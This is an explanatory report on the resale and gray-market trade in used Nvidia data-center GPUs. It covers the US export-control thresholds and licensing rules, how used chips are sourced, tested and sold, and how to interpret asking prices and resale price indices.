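# Secondary and gray markets for used data-center GPUs

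## What the used-GPU market is and which rules follow a chip

A data-center GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, and training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 90% of data-center GPU sales, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The chips are expensive and still work when their first owners want faster ones, so the owners resell them. Buyers find them through brokers (middlemen who match sellers and buyers, often without owning or seeing the goods), in online listings, at liquidations and in electronics markets such as Huaqiangbei in Shenzhen.

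Unlike the trade in used trucks, the trade in used data-center GPUs is subject to US restrictions on where the goods may go. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US license to send the more powerful chips to China. Anyone assessing a secondhand chip therefore has to ask both what it is worth and whether it reached its current location legally.

### The chips and the forms they come in

The A100 and H100 are the older models on the market. The A100 uses Nvidia's Ampere architecture, which Del Sozzo and colleagues date to 2020, and the H100 uses Hopper, which followed in 2022. Units of either model could have been in use for years before resale. The H200 is a later Hopper chip with more memory. The B200 (Blackwell, 2024) and B300 (Blackwell Ultra, 2025) are recent enough that a unit offered in 2026 may well be new or nearly new.

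Nvidia has sold the A100 and H100 in two forms. One is a card for a PCIe slot, a computer's standard expansion slot, and it fits almost any server with enough power and cooling. The other is a module called SXM. Several of these modules, usually eight, sit on a shared board that links them at high speed, and Nvidia sells the assembly to server makers under the name HGX. A loose SXM module is of little use without a matching board, so SXM GPUs are usually sold as whole eight-GPU servers. The form also matters for tracing chips, because a card fits in hand luggage while an eight-GPU server travels as freight.

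### Four sales that reports often mix

In the first sale, a chip, usually inside a server, passes from the maker's authorized channel to its first owner. The secondary market is all resale after that, lawful or not. A used chip is one that has run in a data center before its resale. Many chips on the secondary market are unused because their buyers resold them unopened.

Suppose a cloud company in Texas replaces its A100 servers and sells the old ones to a university in Ohio. This is a lawful sale of used hardware, and it requires no export license because the servers stay in the country.

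Suppose a shop in Shenzhen sells an A100 that a Chinese firm imported in 2021, when that was lawful. This is a gray-market sale, meaning a sale outside the maker's authorized channels. But the gray market in China also includes chips whose export broke US law, and a customer may have no way to tell the two kinds apart.

Smuggled new chips get much of the news coverage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, steered $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed most of them on to China. If the allegation is right, this was diversion, which means sending a chip to a destination or user other than the one declared or licensed. The servers came from the manufacturer, so the case concerns new chips and has little to do with the disposal of old ones.

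An H100 that ran for two years in a Malaysian data center and was then shipped to Shenzhen without a license would be a smuggled used chip. This example is hypothetical because documented cases are hard to find. Epoch AI's table of alleged smuggling cases lists the number and model of the chips but not whether they had been used. Smuggled chips can be new, and used chips can be sold legally, so readers who see "secondhand Nvidia chips" in a story about smuggling should check which of these sales the evidence concerns.

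### Why a used chip needs the same license as a new one

US export controls apply to the item itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them, keeps a list of controlled goods. Entry 3A090 covers powerful AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The text of 3A090 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines the chips by their computing performance and has no exemption for age, condition, price or number of previous owners.

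The main test is a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) the chip can do per second. Data sheets count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the rate on the data sheet. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under paragraph 3A090.a.

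The A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, which is 4% over the 4,800 threshold. The 8-bit rate gives the same result. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites 624 trillion operations a second from Nvidia's data sheet, and 624 times 8 is also 4,992. The regulation's own example, 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, comes to exactly 4,800. A chip under 4,800 can still need a license under a second test, for chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. That test applies when TPP is at least 1,600 and TPP divided by the die area in square millimeters is at least 5.92.

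A used A100 still exceeds the threshold, though by a thin margin, because the regulation uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims for the model. A card that has run hot for five years therefore counts the same as a new one. Sellers can also overestimate a chip's rate, because data sheets often list a higher figure for "sparse" matrices, in which many entries are zero and the hardware can skip them. The rule counts only the lower, dense rate.

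The H100 is clearly above the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP is the power of about 750 H100s or H200s. That is roughly 16,000 TPP per chip, more than three times the threshold.

### Where a license is needed in December 2026

The rules cover three movements, two of which happen entirely outside the United States. An export sends a chip out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) changes its end user or end use within one foreign country, for example when a data center sells its old servers to another company there.

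Until November 2026, all three needed a license for export to about 40 countries, and for export anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or a similar place, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The strictest treatment applies to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

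A rule in force since 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties. It also restricts data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this restriction can apply to chips already installed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists no new performance threshold among the rule's significant changes, so the 4,800 figure appears to still apply. A worldwide license requirement from January 2025, which BIS had said it would not enforce, has been removed, but older copies of 3A090 still show it.

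A firm in Malaysia that sells its used H100 servers to another Malaysian firm now needs a US license for the sale, unless the exception applies. A sale of the same servers to a German company in Germany generally doesn't need one, unless the German company is buying for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that its existing control covers direct or indirect purchases on behalf of Chinese companies, and as maintaining that it always did.

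In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some license applications for exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule lists the H200 as an example, and the less powerful A100 and H100 also fall below both limits. The B300 is far above the TPP limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues give it about 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which means a TPP of at least 36,000. Singh (2026) likewise reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Blackwell processors remain barred from export to China.

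An American owner could in principle apply to send used H100s to China, but the conditions make that look unlikely. An applicant must report how many units of the product have gone to US customers, and must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity those customers need. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the US volume, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample of the goods. Unlike Nvidia, a broker with forty old servers probably cannot produce this paperwork, and the foundry certification hardly makes sense for a chip made in 2021.

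The softer policy also covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports and in-country transfers, and for everything bound for Russia, Iran and the rest of Group D:5. A used H100 in Singapore is therefore less likely to be licensed for sale to a buyer in Shanghai than an identical one in Ohio.

Resale does not erase an earlier violation either. General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations bars anyone from knowingly dealing in an item that has moved without a required license. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes how BIS applied this to Huawei's Ascend chips, treating the sale, financing, repair or use of a chip that lacked authorization as a further violation. The prohibition is not limited to Chinese chips, so the same reasoning would apply to a smuggled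 H100 even when it reaches its third or fourth owner.

### What an A100 on sale in China proves

Before the autumn of 2022, exporters could ship A100s to ordinary commercial customers in China without a license of this kind. BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, and most took effect by 21 October, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). Chinese companies had been buying the chip legally, and Gupta and colleagues report that they hurried to stockpile it once they saw restrictions coming. Those A100s are now several years old, the age at which data centers replace their hardware. A used A100 on sale in Shenzhen may come from that stock, so its presence alone does not prove smuggling, though a production date after October 2022 would be harder to explain.

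The H100 had no such period of unrestricted sale, because its architecture appeared in the same year as the controls. Barring a very early shipment, an H100 in China either arrived under a license, which the January 2026 policy has made more plausible, or was exported in violation of US law.

Other models lie in between. The first controls tested both a chip's computing power and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with slower links. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test and widened the license requirement to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. That rule, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gave 3A090 its present form. Nvidia then designed the H20 and sold it to China in large numbers before Washington imposed a license requirement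 on it in April 2025. Used A800s, H800s and H20s in China may therefore have been exported there lawfully. Whether a chip needed a license also depends on where it was sent. Malaysia and Singapore joined the list of license destinations only in November 2026, so an H100 sent to an ordinary customer there in 2024 needed no license for the destination.

Gupta and colleagues argue that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, evaded the export controls. They cite one project that names A100s in its code repository and another, by a team they connect with Tencent, that used eight H100s. The A100s are weaker evidence because Gupta and colleagues also describe lawful sales and stockpiling of that chip. The H100s are better evidence, though eight GPUs are few enough that the team could have rented them abroad.

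Resale inside China is an in-country transfer. On the face of the US rules, it would need a license, which BIS would presumptively deny, even for an A100 lawfully imported in 2021. Epoch AI notes, however, that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Dealers there can therefore advertise openly, and an advertisement is weak evidence of how the chips entered the country.

### Counting unlike chips together

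Because GPU models differ so much in computing power, a simple count of chips can mislead. Analysts convert counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI bases the conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second. An A100 counts for about 0.32, so a shipment of 400 A100s comes to about 126 H100e. A B300 counts for roughly 2.3, as much as about seven A100s.

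H100-equivalents measure only computing power. The H20 computes far less than an H100 but has 96 gigabytes of memory against the H100's usual 80, and for some AI work buyers are paying for the memory. H100-equivalents are therefore suitable for adding up computing power across a market but are a poor guide to the price of a particular used chip.

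## Where used GPUs come from and how they are sold

A cloud company with a rack of used A100s will usually sell it when a buyer offers more than the company expects to earn by renting it out, after paying for electricity, repairs and floor space. That calculation can change when newer chips arrive, a contract expires, or the company loses a large customer or becomes insolvent.

### Why owners sell

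Newer chips matter most where electricity is scarce, because old servers take up power that newer ones would use more efficiently. An A100 SXM module draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the H100 does about three times as much computing, or roughly 1.8 times as much per watt. An owner that can't get more power may remove A100s that still work to make room for newer chips.

In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Mihir Kshirsagar argues that an old chip's resale value approaches zero once its electricity and cooling cost more than its work is worth. Nvidia says older chips move to less demanding jobs, from training models to running them and then to general scientific computing. Kshirsagar doubts that there are enough buyers for this. A used H100 is useful only to someone with power, cooling, networking and trained staff, and he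 thinks the companies that have these are largely the ones trying to sell. He also notes that the hourly rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 to $2.10 by December 2025.

Rents have since risen. H100 rents went up 35% in 2026, and even A100s cost more to rent than in January, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Volny.cz's *Chcete pořádně vydělat?* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, claims to have extended contracts for its A100s to as late as 2029. CoreWeave has borrowed against its H100s, according to PC Gamer's *Startups are using Nvidia's AI GPUs as collateral to secure loans*, so it has an interest in making old chips look valuable. Still, the rise in rents removes much of Kshirsagar's evidence for weak demand, though his point about who can house a used server stands.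 Higher rents also give owners a reason to wait before selling. Big Data Supply's *Selling AI GPUs* recommends selling A100s and H100s in 2026, but the company buys used hardware and needs the stock.

GPUs can reach the used market when a contract ends. Leased servers go back to a finance firm, which probably has no data center to put them in. A cloud company that rented its GPUs to one customer for three years has to find another customer or sell them. Warranties often run out at about the same time, after which the owner pays for failures. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) cites industry sources who say that warranties normally last three years and that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. Lessors rarely publish what they do with returned GPUs, so it's unclear how many reach the market this way. CoreWeave's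 extensions show that an expiring contract can also be renewed.

Losing customers can lead companies to sell even new chips. After the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips in November 2026, sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had apparently meant for data centers serving those companies. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, told CNBC that one seller had cited the rule as its reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* found no confirmed buyers.

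### Insolvency, and a sale of data centers

Insolvent owners sell GPUs to repay their creditors. No liquidation or lender's sale of data-center GPUs seems to have been reported from the appointment of a liquidator through to the buyer, though a full search of court records might find such a case. These sales should be the best-documented source of used GPUs, since bankruptcy courts publish bids and name the winners.

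The nearest substitute is the bankruptcy of Poolin, a crypto miner, although it concerns two data center sites in Texas and no GPUs. The Block's *Hut 8 wins bidding for Poolin’s Texas data centers* (2026) covers the sale up to the choice of a buyer. Poolin wound down its operations at the sites and filed for Chapter 11 protection in July 2026, with debts of about $173.1 million. (Chapter 11 usually leaves a company's managers in charge under court supervision, so there may be no liquidator to appoint.)

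Before the auction, Thor CALAP set minimum prices with stalking-horse bids of $15 million for the Pyote site and $37 million for the Tarbush site. DigiPower X then offered $36.5 million for Pyote, and a company acting for Fluidstack, an AI cloud firm, offered $100.5 million for Tarbush. Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, won with a bid of $140 million for both sites, according to a court filing on 23 September. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 29 September.

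The opening bids totaled $52 million, and the two backup bids totaled $137 million. The opening bids were therefore a very poor guide to value, and opening bids for GPUs could be too.

A sale of GPUs under this procedure would leave a similar public record, but the buyer would know less about the goods than a bidder for a site, who can visit it and check the power connection. The law firm Goodwin (2024) explains that the buyer in a US bankruptcy sale can receive assets free of liens (creditors' claims on them). In return, the buyer takes them "as-is, where-is", with few warranties, no recourse and little time to inspect. A bidder for a thousand GPUs therefore has to accept that some may fail soon after delivery.

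Lenders could also become sellers. PC Gamer reports that Fluidstack raised over $10 billion against its Nvidia GPUs and that CoreWeave secured up to $9.9 billion against its H100s. It presumes that lenders would sell the chips after a default, but gives no example of one doing so. US lenders can often sell seized collateral privately, so the price of even a large sale might not become public.

### The steps of a sale

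A cloud company in Texas might sell thirty of its A100 servers through a hardware-disposal firm. Such firms collect retired equipment, erase its data, test it, and then resell or recycle it.

The sale starts with an inventory in which the cloud company lists each server and GPU by model and serial number. The disposal firm checks this list against what it collects. The buyer may at first see only a description. Core 4 Solutions, a US reseller of used hardware, has advertised a lot of this size on its website, with 240 A100s in thirty servers. The advertisement includes a part number for the GPUs, which identifies the model but not the individual units, as serial numbers would.

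A serial number may not be enough to identify an earlier owner. Indulgexpress' *Nvidia's Blackwell chips surface in China* describes a rack of new-generation Nvidia chips that a Shanghai company had pledged for a loan. A public warranty database linked the rack's serial number to its manufacturer, Gigabyte, but the first buyer remained unclear. Gigabyte's sales records would presumably help, but a secondhand buyer has no access to them.

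The next step is data wiping, which concerns the servers' drives more than the GPUs. SiliconX has put a grading report online that is probably a demonstration rather than a record of a real sale, but it shows what such a document can contain. It lists three servers as wiped under two standards, NIST 800-88 and IEEE 2883. It marks wiping as not applicable for the 24 GPUs, because their memory loses its contents without power. The cloud company needs a record like this to show its customers that their data are gone.

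The disposal firm then tests the hardware, typically by running heavy calculations and watching for crashes, memory errors and slow results. Sims Lifecycle Services, a disposal firm, suggests that buyers also ask whether the firmware is authentic and whether the chips were checked for silent data corruption, meaning wrong answers returned without an error. These are sensible questions, though Sims has a commercial interest in them because it sells certified GPUs.

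A buyer can test how a used GPU performs now, but would also like to know how heavily it has been used. The GPU stores counts of certain memory errors but apparently doesn't record its hours of use. Temperature and workload logs are normally on the owner's systems, so the buyer sees them only if the owner shares them.

Disposal firms use the test results to grade equipment. The SiliconX report assigns grades A, B and C, and lists two GPUs with too many uncorrectable memory errors for recycling. It cites version 0.9 of a grading standard, which suggests that the standard is still a draft, and firms may grade the same equipment differently. Sellers also distinguish "used" from "refurbished". According to Hashrate Index, a used unit is sold as it left its previous deployment, while a refurbished one has passed tests and may carry a warranty. Buyers should ask for the disposal firm's full test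 results for each serial number, since a single grade for thirty servers can hide several bad GPUs.

The disposal firm quotes the cloud company a price to buy the servers and quotes the buyer a price to sell them. Neither customer normally sees the other's quote. If a broker joins the chain, the cloud company may not know who the final buyer is, and the buyer may not know where the servers came from. This suits brokers, who would lose their commission if the two sides dealt directly, but it also hides information that export investigators would want.

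For a large order, the buyer may pay a deposit or put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the seller delivers. Escrow protects the buyer against a seller who takes the money and disappears. It does not show that the goods are legal, but the escrow agent learns who is paying whom. A customer in Shanghai put about $3 million into escrow for more than a dozen new Blackwell servers, according to contracts and transaction records that reporters saw for The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese buyers are ordering Nvidia’s newest AI chips, defying US curbs*.

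The servers then travel as freight, and the buyer may have to prepare a room for them. Core 4's thirty servers are liquid-cooled and come with a separate rack to distribute the coolant, so they can't run in an ordinary air-cooled server room. The carrier knows the delivery address, but Nvidia and the server's manufacturer may never learn it. On delivery, the buyer can compare serial numbers with the inventory and repeat the tests before releasing the escrow.

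Used data-center GPUs often have little or no manufacturer's warranty left. With a normal three-year term, the warranty on an A100 server bought in 2021 ran out in 2024. An H100 server bought in early 2024 would have a few months left at the end of 2026, and a buyer should get written confirmation that the warranty transfers to a second owner. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, BNN Bloomberg notes, so buyers there get no manufacturer's warranty on them. Some resellers offer their own support. Core 4, for example, sells a maintenance program with engineers on call at all hours. Unlike a warranty, a maintenance contract costs the buyer extra.

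### The channels compared

Brokers can offer very large quantities of GPUs because they don't need to hold stock. Edgevana's *GPU Hardware For Purchase* (2026), a web page dated 26 May, listed 158,272 GPUs in eight lots. One lot consisted of 3,904 B300s that would ship from the United States four to six weeks after an order. Another 146,160 GPUs were in 2,030 GB300 NVL72 racks, each with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. Such a rack costs up to $6.5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*, so these racks would be worth as much as $13 billion. Given that value, Edgevana was probably listing what suppliers had told it they could deliver rather than stock it held, and other brokers may have been offering the same racks. These chips were new, but adding up brokers' lists is an unreliable way to estimate the supply of used ones too.

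Hardware-disposal firms generally handle the equipment themselves. Procurri's *Buy and Sell GPUs* offers used and refurbished A100s and H100s alongside new ones, and Hashrate Index lists Procurri among several firms that buy equipment from large data centers, test it and resell it. Some hold R2v3 certification, a standard for responsible recycling and data wiping. An owner worried about leaked data has good reason to choose a certified firm over a broker, even if it pays less.

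Asking prices on eBay are public. When H100 cards were new and scarce, TechRadar's *Top Nvidia graphics cards are on eBay now* found at least eight listed at $39,995 to just under $46,000, with some sellers asking as little as $36,000. These figures are not sale prices, and a listing with a "best offer" button can sell at a price the public never sees.

Auctions are better for finding out what a buyer was willing to pay. In 2024 the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a retired supercomputer with 8,064 processors and no GPUs, for $480,085. Tom's Hardware estimated that this was about 2% of the machine's original cost, which it conservatively assumed was $25 million. The buyer had to remove the racks, and the price didn't include network cables. The seller warned, as quoted by PC Gamer, that about 1% of the nodes had failed, mostly because of memory errors that it would not repair. The price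 of a seven-year-old machine without GPUs is a poor guide to the value of an A100, but the auction produced a public price and a list of defects, which private sales rarely do.

Matching platforms are the newest channel. Compute Exchange, which began as a marketplace for renting reserved GPU capacity, opened a market for used and refurbished GPUs on 17 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). A buyer submits a request, the platform matches it with what it calls qualified suppliers, and its staff help with sourcing, logistics and closing the deal. Brokers do much the same, though Compute Exchange describes itself as neutral between buyers and suppliers.

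Compute Exchange's statements about demand are a seller's claims. In its launch announcement, Compute Exchange (2026) reported growing demand for H100s and A100s, with requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. By September, its chief executive, Carmen Li, cited requests for up to 20,000 nodes, or 160,000 GPUs if each node had eight. She also told SiliconANGLE that the company had filled at most about 40% of the volume requested because its inventory was limited.

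That could mean that used GPUs are scarce, which would fit with rising rents and owners who prefer to wait. But the 40% can't be used to measure any shortage of them, because a buyer can send the same request to five platforms for free. Li's figure also doesn't separate hardware sales from Compute Exchange's contracts for rented capacity.

Compute Exchange also offers what it calls "independent GPU verification" so that buyers can check a GPU's condition before they pay. The tool it uses, SiliconMark, comes from Silicon Data, which also publishes GPU price benchmarks. Li founded Silicon Data before she took over Compute Exchange in October 2025. The tests may well be accurate, but because the person who runs the marketplace also founded the testing company, they are not independent in the sense a buyer would expect.

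SiliconMark was designed for people who rent GPUs and want to know whether they are getting the performance they pay for, according to GamesBeat's *Silicon Data unveils SiliconMark benchmark tool for rented decentralized GPUs*. The article compares it to Carfax, a US service that sells the histories of used cars. But while a benchmark can measure a chip's performance in minutes, it can't show how many years the chip ran hot or who owned it. A careful buyer would ask for the SiliconMark results, the previous owner's logs and a second test at delivery.

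Other platforms promise more open prices. In August, Nodestream (2026), which belongs to the computing company Blockware, announced a trading venue that shows prices, quantities, locations and lead times. Nodestream also brokers hardware and rents out GPUs, so it may have an interest in those prices.

| Channel | Typical lot | Who sees the price | Identity checks | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers | A few servers to thousands of GPUs | The parties, and often only their own side | Up to the broker; Edgevana sells to "qualified buyers" | Commission or markup, rarely published |
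| Hardware-disposal firms | Single cards to full racks | The firm sees both prices; each customer sees one | Business accounts and a record of custody | Markup or a share of the proceeds |
| eBay | Usually single cards or servers | Everyone sees the asking price; an accepted offer may stay private | Account checks by eBay; anything more is up to the seller | A percentage of the sale, paid by the seller |
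| Auctions | A whole system or site | Everyone, if the auctioneer or court publishes the result | Registration; a bankruptcy court names the winner | Vary; the buyer often pays for removal |
| Matching platforms | One server to thousands | The matched parties; everyone on Nodestream, for listed prices | "Qualified" suppliers at Compute Exchange, with no published criteria | None stated in Compute Exchange's announcement |

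The entries on checks and fees are partly based on general practice in hardware resale, because few of these companies publish their terms. "Qualified" could mean that a platform reviewed a buyer's company records or only that the buyer has a working email address. An owner should ask what it means before handing over any servers, since the duty to obtain an export license still applies when a platform finds the buyer.

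### The Core 4 listing of October 2026

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions listed an entire used AI cluster on eBay for $59.7 million or best offer. The cluster had 9,600 A100s in 1,200 computing servers. Each of its 300 racks held four computing servers and three smaller management servers. Each computing server had eight 40-gigabyte A100 SXM modules, two AMD processors and a terabyte of main memory.

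Core 4 was asking $199,000 a rack, or about $49,750 a server and $6,220 a GPU. The per-GPU figure includes everything else in the racks. Tom's Hardware valued the GPUs alone at about $24 million, or $2,500 each, the processors at $3 million and the memory at $1.1 million. These parts total $28.1 million, less than half of Core 4's total asking price.

Tom's Hardware nevertheless considered the price reasonable, since its estimate left out the racks, power supplies, cooling and network cards. These would have to be worth $31.6 million to make up the difference. Clubic's *NVIDIA : un supercalculateur géant avec 9 600 GPU A100* reports eight fast network cards in each computing server, or 9,600 in total. If the cards alone made up the difference, each would be worth about $3,300, more than a GPU. The estimate of the parts is rough, with memory at only about 78 cents a gigabyte, but even if the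 memory were worth five times as much, the three groups of parts would total less than $33 million. Unless the GPUs were worth far more than $2,500 each, Core 4 was either asking a large premium for a complete system or starting high and expecting offers.

A buyer might have paid some premium for Core 4's cluster. Tom's Hardware puts the price of a new GB300 rack at up to $6.5 million and reports long waiting lists. At that price, $59.7 million buys nine racks with 648 GPUs, or about 1,500 H100 equivalents, while Core 4's cluster provides about 3,000 for the same money. But the cluster's A100s would draw about four times as much electricity as the new racks, based on the chips' maximum power ratings, and the comparison ignores the newer chips' larger memories and their speed on 4-bit numbers. The cluster would therefore suit a buyer with plenty of cheap power, while an owner short of power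 might want to sell it.

Core 4 said the racks still worked and came from a large cloud environment, according to Soha's *Cụm máy tính AI gần 1.550 tỷ đồng được rao bán*. None of the coverage names the previous owner. The terms excluded returns, so any serious bidder for the 9,600 used GPUs would have wanted to inspect the racks first. The eBay page offered free FedEx Ground delivery within the United States, or overnight delivery for $50. Those options are unsuitable for 300 server racks and probably came from a standard form for parcels. The buyer and seller would have had to arrange freight, inspection and payment privately.

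Tom's Hardware counted 11 people watching the eBay listing and one who had put the cluster in a shopping cart, which doesn't commit anyone to buy. Core 4 closed the listing on 28 October because the item was no longer available, and Mint reports no confirmed sale. A buyer may have agreed a price directly with Core 4, perhaps to avoid eBay's fee, since even 2% of the $59.7 million asking price is about $1.2 million. The owner may also have sold the racks through another reseller, split them up or decided to keep them. The listing therefore can't be counted as a sale of the 9,600 A100s.

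## Working out what a used A100 or H100 is worth

A seller can price a used GPU either by comparing it with similar units on the market or by estimating what it will earn over the rest of its working life. Neither method is precise. In 2026, quotes for a used H100 outside China ran from about $16,000 to $30,000, and quotes for a used A100 from about $2,000 to nearly $19,000.

Most of these figures are for used chips, but some secondary-market listings are for unused ones. The second method relies on rental rates, which cover chips of any age.

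### Why quotes for the same model disagree

Many quotes leave out details that change the price. The A100 came with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and each version came as a card or an SXM module. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a compilation by a consultancy for drug and biotech companies, lists a refurbished 40-gigabyte A100 from a specialist dealer at about $7,800. But an individual seller asked $4,500 for a 40-gigabyte card in April 2025, and a Reddit commenter said in August 2026 that used A100s were selling for $2,000 to $4,000 on eBay. Part of the gap pays for the dealer's testing and warranty. Philpot estimates in *Used GPUs for AI* that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones.

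A module can be worth less or more than a card. Another Reddit commenter valued a loose 40-gigabyte A100 module at about $2,500 because most people can't use one. H100 modules, however, cost more than cards. IntuitionLabs reports that Compute Exchange's range for the third quarter of 2026 was $22,000 to $27,000 for a used module and $16,000 to $20,000 for a card. This is probably because hobbyists buy single A100s and want something that fits their computer, while H100 buyers are mostly filling servers, where the module is faster.

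A price per GPU may also include a share of a server. Philpot puts a used eight-GPU H100 server, with processors and memory, at $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, or $18,750 to $22,500 per GPU. He also mentions an eBay listing for an eight-A100 board at about $14,500. If the board included the GPUs, the price was about $1,800 per GPU, less than almost any other quote. Buyers should check what such a listing includes. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) reports that eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single cards, though Barkr calls the data initial and doesn't say how many sales it covers.

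Most of these numbers are asking prices. IntuitionLabs could not retrieve eBay's records of completed sales, and Compute Exchange bases its ranges on supplier quotes and broker data. No source appears to have measured how far used GPUs sell below their asking prices. The nearest evidence comes from rentals. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found that B200s rented for an average of $3.82 an hour in private deals in April 2026, 27% below the listed rate of $5.24. The same discount would reduce a $25,000 asking price for an H100 to $18,250, but hardware sellers may discount more or less than rental providers do.

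Residual value, a used chip's price as a share of its original price, is also hard to calculate because only Nvidia and its customers know the original price. Nvidia publishes no list prices for data-center GPUs. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025) cites a dealer who quotes $27,000 to $40,000 for a new H100. A used one that sells for $20,000 has therefore kept 74% of its value if the original price was $27,000, but only 50% if it was $40,000. Epoch AI has to estimate Nvidia's average selling prices from media reports and analysts. It is safer to compare dollar prices and to use percentages only when the publisher states the starting price.

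### What the price series measure

A simple average of resale prices can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a dealer sells ten A100s at $10,000 and ten H100s at $30,000 in January, for an average of $20,000. In February both models are 10% cheaper, but the dealer sells five A100s and fifteen H100s. The average rises to $22,500 because more of the sales are H100s.

A hedonic index avoids this by using a regression to separate the effect of the product from the effect of time. Barkr, which values collateral for lenders, publishes an index of this kind for used GPUs. It doesn't print its equation, but the usual form is:

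ln(price) = model effect + month effect + error

The model effect captures the permanent price difference between models, such as an A100 and an H100. The month effect is the price change that remains. The index for a given month is 100 × e^d, where d is that month's effect minus the base month's effect. In the dealer's case, the index would correctly fall from 100 to 90.

Barkr's index, set at 100 in July 2024, has risen unevenly. It reached 113.9 in June 2025, but averaged about 108 in the last quarter of that year and fell to 105.5 in December. In March 2026 it reached a record 118.2. It gained 7.65% in that month alone, so it must have been at about 110 in February, below its level of the previous June. Barkr gives no sample sizes, so a few unusual sales could have produced much of the March jump.

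The regression also controls only for the variables Barkr includes. Barkr mentions the GPU model but not age, condition or whether the GPU is sold as a loose card or in a complete server. If sellers listed more complete servers and fewer loose cards in March, the index could rise without any change in prices. The data also mix public listings with Barkr's own transaction records, and a larger share of listings would have the same effect.

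Dataku's *The H100 resale market is crashing. Pricing data from 6 months*, published anonymously, tracked listings for H100 modules on four broker sites in 2025. The average asking price fell from $32,500 in January to $20,800 in June and $19,500 in July, a total drop of 40%. By contrast, Barkr's index rose by roughly 14% over the six months to June.

Barkr's index covers all models, so it could hide a fall in H100 prices, but only if other models' prices rose a great deal. If H100s made up half of Barkr's data, the other models would have had to double in price in six months to produce the reported index. Later H100 prices don't reconcile Barkr's index with Dataku's figures either. Barkr put the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 in April 2026, at least 28% above Dataku's July figure, but its index had gained only 4% since June.

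At least one of the two series is therefore a poor guide to H100 prices in 2025, and Barkr's looks more doubtful. Philpot also describes a sharp drop in used H100 prices after a peak of up to $50,000 in mid-2024. IntuitionLabs reports that in December 2025 a Reddit seller offered three unused H100 modules at $18,000 each, close to Dataku's last figure. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction because Dataku doesn't name the four brokers and nobody can check the listings.

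The third series comes from Silicon Data. In September 2026 the company put the residual value of the B200 at 158% of its launch price, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin*, an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, reports from the same data that the H100 was still worth more than half of its launch price and the A100 was worth 25%.

Silicon Data's figure for the A100, 25% of the launch price, is hard to reconcile with prices at Compute Exchange, which Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, also runs. Compute Exchange's range for a used 80-gigabyte A100 was $7,000 to $9,500. If that is 25% of the launch price, an A100 cost $28,000 to $38,000 at launch, but IntuitionLabs gives $10,000 to $12,000 for a new 40-gigabyte card. Silicon Data may have meant the 40-gigabyte version, for which 25% would be about $2,500 to $3,000, in line with the Reddit prices.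 Or it may have started from the price of a whole server.

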